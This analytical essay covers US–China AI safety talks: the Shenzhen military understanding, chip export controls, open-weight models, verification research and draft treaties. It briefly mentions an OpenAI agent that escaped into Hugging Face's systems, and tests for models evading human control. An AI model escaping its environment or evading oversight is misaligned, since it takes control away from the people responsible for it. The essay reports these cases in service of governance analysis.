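The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is unclear because the only detailed description comes from Bessent, who gave more than one version. He told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, according to AsiaOne. In the same interview, he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human. If an officer approved an attack and software then picked the individual targets, the narrower version would be satisfied because a human started the operation, but the broader one would be broken because the software made further military decisions by itself.

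China's official account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. It says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. Xi had used almost the same words at a conference in Shanghai in July, so they are not evidence of a new commitment. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. In 2024, by contrast, both governments publicly affirmed the statement on nuclear weapons.

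The meeting shows that Beijing was willing to discuss AI while the chip dispute was getting worse. The new American rules, issued three days earlier, also covered chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview called for American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. According to the Chinese account, Xi wanted the two countries to lengthen their list of areas for cooperation, shorten their list of problems, and manage the differences they could not yet resolve.

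### The American case for a narrow agenda

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep three subjects out of the dialogue, for somewhat different reasons. They regard chip controls as a separate question, on which people can disagree and still support safety talks. Members of Congress who want stricter controls, for example, can also want both countries to test their models properly. They add that Washington should not use the safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do, which is the aim of its export controls.

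MacCarthy and Schonander would leave out policy on open models, which anyone can download and modify, because of the same worry. Nearly all of China's leading models are open, so Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its industry. The request would also be odd coming from Washington, which encourages American companies to release open models. They would still let experts discuss how to make open models more secure, which is a technical problem for both countries.

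Access to American models is the third subject. Anthropic gave a group of organisations access to Mythos so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The group has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but none of the original members was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government briefly restricted foreign access to a safer version of the model. When MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July, it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. They concede that access might help Chinese institutions defend themselves, but they would leave the subject off the agenda because it has become too politically toxic in Washington.

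Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, also wants a narrow agenda without export controls, but he hopes for more from the talks. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he wants them to aim for safety agreements that would probably hold back Chinese AI development somewhat and put "modest constraints" on American capabilities. At the same time, he wants Washington to tighten its chip controls to keep the largest possible lead.

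It would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept this combination. China would accept limits on its models while the United States made it harder to train them, and any limit would favour whichever country was ahead. Beijing might still agree if it feared the most dangerous models enough to want limits for their own sake. McGuire is right that tighter chip controls don't logically rule out cooperation on safety, but the more a safety agreement restricts China, the more the agreement's value to Beijing depends on US chip policy.

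### Parallel action

Two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment object to mixing the subjects for a different reason. Singer rejects any trade of chips for safety. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that such a deal might fail even if both sides signed it, because making AI safer is a changing technical problem that takes sustained effort, and a government acting only as a favour to a rival will work on it half-heartedly. He thinks Washington should walk away if Chinese officials are interested only in chips.

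Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would take precautions for its own security, whatever the other does. Officials would meet to share warnings and ways of testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a new virus or evading human control. Some of this knowledge could also help a rival build better models, so he suggests weighing the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it.

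Sheehan does not expect the two sides to trust each other, but he argues that American officials can often tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. Without any information, each government will assume the other is racing ahead recklessly.

An invented example shows the limits of parallel action. Suppose a country loses 2 points by testing its own models but gains 3. It should run the tests whatever its rival does, and a dialogue can help it run them better. Suppose also that a country that delays a powerful new model loses 6 points of advantage but makes both countries safer by 4 points each. If both delay, each gains 8 and loses 6, for a net gain of 2. If only one delays, it has a net loss of 2, while its rival gains 4 without giving anything up. Each will therefore delay only if it can rely on the other to delay too.

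Parallel action can produce the tests but not the delay. It could help indirectly if part of the loss from waiting comes from exaggerated fears about the other side. If better information reduced that loss from 6 to 3, each country would gain by delaying even if the other did not. That reduction seems optimistic for two countries that both want to win. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough, and regards binding agreements as a bonus.

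Leaving chips off the agenda does little harm if the aim is parallel action, because neither side is bargaining for concessions from the other. It could do much more harm if the governments eventually need a mutual delay, which they would have to negotiate and check.

### Why Chinese officials and scholars object to the separation

The Chinese diplomats in Geneva treated relief from export controls as part of any serious conversation about AI. Chinese scholars took a softer position in 2026. Few asked for chips to be on the agenda, but they argued that American restrictions would affect the talks whether or not anyone discussed them there.

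Fudan University calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. Fudan's argument is that Beijing can see whether Washington sells the chips, whereas anyone can promise to take safety seriously. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, is more concerned about timing and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Her long list of subjects for the talks, from attacks on infrastructure to protecting children, does not include chips.

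Some also suspect that Washington uses safety as an excuse. In the summer of 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model close to the best American ones, people in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had distilled American models, meaning they had used those models' outputs to train their own. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. According to Xiao, China's commerce ministry accused the Americans of double standards and "AI hegemonism". *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, wants reciprocal exchanges on testing and incidents but says China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules "defined unilaterally by the US".

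Safety can be separated from chip controls, at least partly. Beijing joined the nuclear statement in 2024 and agreed to the incident channel in 2026 without getting the controls lifted. In November, Washington did almost exactly what Xiao had asked it not to do, and Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI risks. The restrictions may still make Beijing less willing to share anything sensitive, but that is harder to test. It could explain the lack of detail so far, but so could American reluctance. In September, Trump said he did not want new guardrails because he wanted to preserve his country's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xiao also faults Beijing for never publishing an agenda of its own.

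Beijing's interest in chips has also become more complicated. By May 2026 the US government had reportedly approved H200 purchases by about ten Chinese companies, at up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had not yet delivered any. The American rules gave Washington a share of the revenue and sent the chips through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering, according to Fudan University. Some officials in Beijing also worried about depending on American chips while China was building up its own industry. In November Bessent still spoke of a "paucity of orders". Access to the H200 may therefore be worth less in negotiations than it would have been in Geneva, though Beijing would presumably value more advanced chips and the machines to make them.

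### Do the talks buy time for China?

American hawks distrust the dialogue for almost the opposite reason. In their view, which Kimmel describes without fully sharing, Beijing has little reason to concede anything. Long negotiations put off changes to the status quo, which is probably what China wants in some areas. The hawks point to earlier promises, such as the 2015 agreement between Xi and President Obama that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. That agreement was short-lived, and nobody could enforce it because it depended on a government's intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge.

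Hawks also warn that the two governments can use the same words to mean different things. Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", a phrase that might refer to protecting users from a faulty model or protecting China from foreign technology. An agreement to share information about "controllable" AI could leave each side reporting on a different problem.

If Beijing hoped the dialogue would hold off American restrictions, it has had little success. Washington restricted access to Anthropic's models in June and tightened its chip rules in November. But outsiders can't know how many other restrictions, if any, the administration dropped to protect the talks. The trade truce has probably restrained Washington more than the AI dialogue has, since breaking it could cut American companies off from Chinese rare earths.

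Kimmel makes the less partisan point that both governments may like talks that achieve nothing. A dialogue gives them something to announce after a difficult summit and makes them look responsible. It can also help them put off binding rules. This explanation fits a year in which they announced a dialogue in May and again in September, then apparently missed the next round in November.

### What people who have done this before expect

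Kimmel published his poll of seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial dialogues (known as Track II) in September 2026, before the Washington summit. The former officials had taken part in talks under Obama, Trump or Biden. Each person rated each of the twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that government talks would lead to meaningful progress) and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel took some topics from earlier research on promising subjects for US–China talks and others from news coverage.

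The two groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics better than even odds. The Track II group was more hopeful and also considered the topics more urgent. Four topics scored best when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that AI models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
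- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The first three mostly concern people both governments want to stop. Kimmel recommends a working group that starts with easy exchanges of information on these threats and becomes more ambitious later.

The poll is too small to support a precise ranking. If one of seven respondents changed an answer from 1 to 5, the group's average would rise by almost 0.6 points. All the former officials were American, so the poll doesn't directly show what Chinese negotiators would accept. It is more useful as a sign of how differently two groups of specialists see the same talks. Memories of past failures may make former officials too pessimistic, and people in unofficial dialogues may be too hopeful because they have never had to get government approval.

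The poll also can't show whether leaving chips out was wise, because its questions covered topics for a safety dialogue, not what would happen to the topics left out.

### Progress on chips and progress on everything else

The table compares the subjects of the talks with the subjects that most American supporters want to exclude.

| Subject | Part of the AI talks? | Change from May 2024 to early December 2026 |
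|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Yes | Both presidents affirmed it in 2024 |
| Other military decisions | Yes | An understanding that only Washington has described |
| AI incidents | Yes | Agreement on a channel, with no public definition of an incident |
| Testing methods | Yes | Plans to share them, with no announced result |
| Chip export controls | No | Conditional H200 sales, then tighter rules on other access |
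| Access to American models | No | New American restrictions |
| Policy on open models | No | No agreement |

The governments have not negotiated a settlement on any of the excluded subjects. Washington relaxed one chip control in January 2026, when it set terms for H200 sales, but that was four months before the presidents agreed to restart the dialogue. It also imposed the November restrictions on its own. The AI talks therefore don't explain either the loosening or the tightening of chip controls.

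There is also little sign that leaving chips off the agenda has made the chip dispute harder to settle. Congress was already considering stricter controls before the May summit, and China had been building its own chip industry for years. Both would probably have continued even if the two governments had never discussed AI safety, so the extra harm from deferral, L in the earlier rule, looks small so far. But this is a weak test of the tactic, because two rounds of talks in two and a half years could hardly have changed the dispute much either way.

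The governments have made some progress on the subjects they kept on the agenda, though mostly in the form of statements and plans. The nuclear statement is the firmest result and was the easiest to reach, because neither government wanted to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The incident channel could prove more useful. To meet the standard set out at the beginning, it needs to produce a specific result, such as one government warning the other in time for it to act. Neither government has announced such a warning, though they might prefer to keep one secret.

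## Which AI disputes can wait

The incident channel could operate for years without the two governments settling anything they left out of the talks. Two more years would make little difference to some of these disputes, but in others it could remove options that exist today. The historical cases suggest five questions for telling them apart:

1. Is the agreed part worth having even if nobody settles the rest? The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests was.
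2. Will waiting bring useful knowledge? It did for chemical weapons, because negotiators used the time to try out inspections.
3. Does the disputed activity stand still? Claims to Antarctica did, but missiles with multiple warheads did not.
4. Will each side still have something to trade? Governments that wanted to sell more food had less to offer after each round of industrial tariff cuts.
5. Is there a date for returning to the issue, and does the side that prefers delay lose something if talks fail? The WTO farm talks had only the date.

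The table applies the first four questions to five AI disputes, assuming that Washington and Beijing postpone each one until December 2028. Neither government has announced a date for negotiating any of them, so for now the answer to the fifth question is no for all five.

| Dispute | Is a safety deal useful without it? | Would waiting bring knowledge? | Does the activity stand still? | Does leverage survive? |
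|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Yes | Some | No | Mostly, but it shrinks |
| Open-weight models | Partly | Yes | No, and releases are permanent | There is little to begin with |
| Limits on frontier development | Partly | Yes, if companies share data | No, it is speeding up | Depends on who is ahead |
| Verification | Yes, for simple exchanges | Only if researchers do the work | No, uncounted chips accumulate | Mostly |
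| Political control of content | Yes | Little | No, but the risk is lower | There is little to lose |

### How much two years could change

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. If that average holds, Chinese developers would match today's best American models by mid-2027. But the gap has ranged from four to 14 months, and newer measurements show conflicting trends.

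In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that DeepSeek V4, then the strongest Chinese model, was eight months behind and that the gap was widening, The Decoder reported. In July Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat leading American models in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap in October at about 3 percent, the smallest on record. By December the best Chinese model scored 47 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But that Chinese model had ranked fourth in the world until the index switched to harder tests in late October, according to Qi's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026).

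Each government can therefore find a number that supports what it already believes. This makes a freeze hard to negotiate, because the two sides would disagree about whose lead it preserved. But if Oran Young is right, the same uncertainty could make both more willing to accept a general rule.

The technology is also advancing faster. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Developers can add computing capacity quickly, and have built a frontier data centre in around four months.

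### Chip export controls

China has far fewer advanced chips than the United States. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates that China has 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or less than 6 percent. The true number may be higher because of smuggling. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

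The dispute over chip controls is one of the easier ones to postpone, because Washington can later sell chips it has withheld but can't take back chips it has sold. The United States would also keep its controls, and the leverage they provide, after signing an agreement on AI incidents. Stewart reports research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply, so Beijing will probably still want concessions in 2028.

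China may want American chips less by 2028, however. Its own chipmakers are growing in a market that American controls protect from competition, and by then they may lobby against buying foreign chips. If so, Washington's best offer would have lost most of its value while it waited. It is hard to tell whether the controls also preserve a useful American lead, because measurements conflict. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests the lead could reach nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

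Governments could learn from the dispute over chip export controls even while they leave it unresolved. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that enforcing the controls would test tools that governments could later use to check a wider AI agreement. The paper's methods for locating exported chips include a video tour of a data centre in which an outside auditor directs the camera. But China might distrust a tool that the United States had first used against it.

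If the two governments wanted to set a date for resuming talks on chips, the clause would have to include a concession from Washington, because it loses least from delay. For example, controls on older chips could expire every two years unless the United States renewed them. Washington would probably refuse this today, but it would be a smaller concession than lifting the controls.

### Models that nobody can recall

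A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Once a company has published them, users can remove the model's safeguards, and the company can't get the copies back. A government that postpones a decision on open-weight models therefore allows, by default, releases in the meantime that it can't later undo.

Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, The Decoder reports. If that continues, anyone will be able to download models as capable as today's best by the middle of 2027, and much stronger ones by the end of a two-year delay.

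These averages can hide important differences, which is a reason to collect more evidence before making rules. In July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was significantly weaker than the most recent frontier models at cyber tasks, despite its success in coding. A rule based on general ability might have blocked a release that did little to help hackers. Open models also help defenders, as they did when an OpenAI agent escaped into Hugging Face's systems.

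But evidence is much less useful if it arrives after a dangerous release. Suppose that publishing a certain kind of model has a 5 percent chance of doing harm worth 100, an expected harm of 5, and that a two-month delay for testing costs the developer 1. The delay breaks even if testing would stop one in five harmful releases, since that prevents expected harm of 1. Most developers would not agree on these numbers, but the example shows why a small chance of permanent harm can justify a short wait.

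The general argument over open models could probably stay off the agenda until 2028. Negotiators should discuss sooner whether developers must test for a short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons, before publishing model weights. Both governments want to keep such weapons from terrorists, so Beijing might accept a testing requirement, even though it would affect Chinese developers most.

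### Limits on frontier development

Some researchers want governments to limit how powerful AI models can become, or how far AI can take over the work of building its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. Both will have advanced in two years. Anthropic already has three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the November one scored well above Fable 5.2 in its tests, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Governments that judge progress only by released models will therefore start negotiating with outdated information.

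The usual proposal is a limit on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. More compute has generally meant a more capable model. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found proposed thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed compute threshold becomes less effective over time. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, to use an invented rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about a ninth as much by late 2028. More companies could then build it, with fewer chips. The problem may already be serious. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to report training above that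 level, would not have covered them.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this very bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the figure covers only most of the year's models, so the very strongest may have used more. Nesov's reply limits the damage, but a treaty that caught only the few largest training runs would still miss models that had recently been at the frontier.

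The best reason to wait is that nobody has a better measure ready. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. Two years of such data could show negotiators what to limit, but they would need to see it, and companies have reasons to hide it. When METR, a group that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed from the public report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers."

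Waiting also risks revealing which side is winning. If automated AI research turned a seven-month lead into a much longer one, the leader would have little reason to accept limits, just as the United States had little reason to give up multiple warheads once they worked. This dispute does worst on the third question. But insisting on limits now would probably achieve nothing, because neither government is offering them, so the practical choice is how to prepare during the delay.

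### Where verification research stands

An agreement to limit training is worth little if either side can cheat unnoticed. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three jobs: checking that monitored data centres follow the rules, tracking every new chip into a monitored data centre, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to remain possible even as dangerous training needs fewer chips, because inspectors can watch declared sites and only a few companies make advanced chips. Finding hidden chips is the least reliable of the three.

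Epoch AI has located data centres that hold about 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

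Researchers have made more progress on the declared sites:

- Inspectors could visit data centres now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The most demanding audits, which include surprise visits, destructive tests of chips and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.
- *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used the electric current flowing into an H200 chip to study whether inspectors could check what the chip was doing. The recordings included training hidden inside work that the operator had declared as serving users.
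- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) works at the level of a whole cluster. It checks the data passing between a data centre and the outside world, and avoids the need for a processor that both countries trust.

Verification is a poor subject to postpone because delay makes it harder. Inspectors may later have to find every chip that goes into use before tracking begins. Governments might reasonably wait to decide how intrusive inspections should be, since better methods could protect more secrets. But they could start joint technical work immediately, as seismologists did in 1976 on detecting nuclear tests, and each could keep a register of its own chips.

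Older treaties also suggest that instruments alone won't be enough. The first START treaty let each side station inspectors around the clock at some of the other's facilities, where they checked every vehicle big enough to carry a banned item, as Wasil and colleagues describe. An opposition group publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Finding hidden chips may similarly depend on employees who are willing to talk.

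### Political control of content

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The United States has no equivalent law for public chatbots, though President Trump ordered federal agencies in 2025 to avoid models with what he called ideological bias. The two governments are unlikely to agree on what a chatbot should say about Taiwan, and they would learn little about each other's position by waiting two more years.

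The dispute over censorship is the strongest candidate for a freeze. The two governments can share a warning about an escaped AI agent without agreeing about censorship, and neither has much to offer the other in exchange for changing its political system. More people outside China will use Chinese models by 2028, which may spread Beijing's restrictions, but other countries can choose different models or modify the open ones.

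The word "controllable" could still bring the dispute into the safety talks, since Chinese officials might count a model's refusal to criticise the government as a success. Listing specific dangers instead of using that word would be safer. The governments could also borrow from the Antarctic Treaty and state that nothing in the agreement accepts or weakens either side's position on content. This clause would stop either government from presenting the agreement as approval of its rules, though it wouldn't reduce censorship.

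### Package deals

The two governments could trade concessions across the harder issues instead of postponing them. For example, Washington could let China buy more advanced chips if they stayed in data centres open to inspection. Beijing would get computing power, and Washington would learn where the chips were and how they were being used. Washington would not get that information if it traded the chips for a general promise to be safe.

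If Washington shipped all the chips first, Beijing would have little reason to keep admitting inspectors, but if inspections came first, Beijing would worry that the chips would never arrive. Small shipments, each following a successful inspection, would leave both sides with something to withhold. The chips would still make Chinese developers more capable, which many members of Congress would oppose even with inspections.

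*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a broader version, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace". Participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. Hatz's review also gives a reason for sharing benefits. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of nuclear technology, in one scholar's account because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could see a limit on AI the same way if it were behind and got nothing in return.

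### Agreeing now on what to do later

In a contingent agreement, the parties decide in advance what they will do if a specified event occurs. This suits parties who disagree about how likely a danger is. Suppose governments A and B consider promising to pause the training of larger models if a certain danger sign appears within two years, and each would lose 10 units from a pause. A thinks the chance of the sign appearing is 5 percent, so it expects to lose only 0.5 by promising. B thinks the chance is 40 percent and that it would lose 50 by carrying on after the sign appeared, so it expects to gain 0.4 × (50 − 10), or 16. A can sign in return for something fairly small, although it would refuse to pause today.

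OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something similar for companies in November 2026. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that each company would adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in using pretraining loss. It doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its model much more capable.

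Choosing the danger sign is difficult for governments too. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researcher Luca Righetti argues that if a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, it is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. It might answer biology questions well without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests whose results would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts. These tests are slow, and a company that didn't want to trigger a pause could avoid running them, so an agreement would also have to treat a refusal to test as a danger sign.

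Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development if audits found unacceptable risks. This is more flexible than a fixed trigger, but it leaves the hardest decision until a crisis, when each government will be thinking about who gains from a pause. A fixed trigger settles that decision in advance, but negotiators may choose the wrong one.

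### What recent treaties would limit, and how they would end

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe, has drafted a much stricter agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets these rules:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²² FLOP | Needs monitoring and approval |
| Further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
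| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Clusters larger than 16 H100 chips | Must move to monitored sites |
| Review | Every three years |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice |

These limits are far below current practice. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), says governments cannot stop people from using open weights that are already public but can prevent large modifications to them. The limit of 16 chips would be hard to enforce, because satellites may miss a site with 600 times as many. MIRI would therefore also rely on chip supply tracking, whistleblower protections and short-notice inspections.

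MIRI does not expect governments to sign its proposed agreement immediately, so it suggests that they begin with a promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, a count of their domestic chips, and early research on verification. They would then warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits. This kind of deferral has a better chance of working than simply waiting, because each step produces something the next one needs. But Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in the published version of the proposal, concede that the political will does not yet exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. By the time governments reached the last step, the agreement's thresholds might be too high.

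The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer followed the usual order, starting research and leaving limits for later. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) instead proposes limiting compute at once and deciding later when to relax the limit. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

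This arrangement does well on the third question, because the activity would be limited while negotiators argued. It does less well on the fifth, because a government that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to end. Finke acknowledges that companies expecting this could spend the time preparing. If the limit instead stayed in place until the parties agreed, governments worried about being trapped might never sign.

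Finke's withdrawal period is only four months, based on the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. It is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts catching up. MIRI's 12-month period would give the remaining members longer to react to a departure, and the departing country would have to help ensure that it could not later build superintelligence. A major power seems unlikely to cooperate with that after deciding to leave.

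### How far the older cases apply

The chemical weapons talks took twenty years, about 34 times the average gap between American and Chinese models. Finke points out that ozone depletion was also slow and roughly linear, while AI progress is fast and exponential. Past successes with long delays are therefore poor evidence that AI disputes can wait. The failures may be more relevant, since even slow-moving missile programmes advanced faster than the negotiations.

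Private companies also hold much of the knowledge AI negotiators need. American and Soviet officials could discuss missiles their own governments controlled, but officials today may have to ask a company what its best unreleased model can do. The ozone talks are a closer match than SALT in this respect, because chemical companies knew the most about possible substitutes and changed their position when they expected regulation.

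Scholars disagree about how much nuclear history can teach us about AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it. Critics point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that governments don't agree on the dangers of AI as they did on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be a source of useful concepts and lessons from past mistakes, and can make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if it isn't a model to copy. Mauricio Baker, one of the reviewed authors, thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments focus on chips and prepare early.

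Chips are only partly comparable to uranium, however. They give off no radiation, so hidden ones are harder to detect. Nuclear inspectors have also never dealt with anything like published model weights, which people can copy around the world in hours, so the older treaties offer very little guidance on open models.
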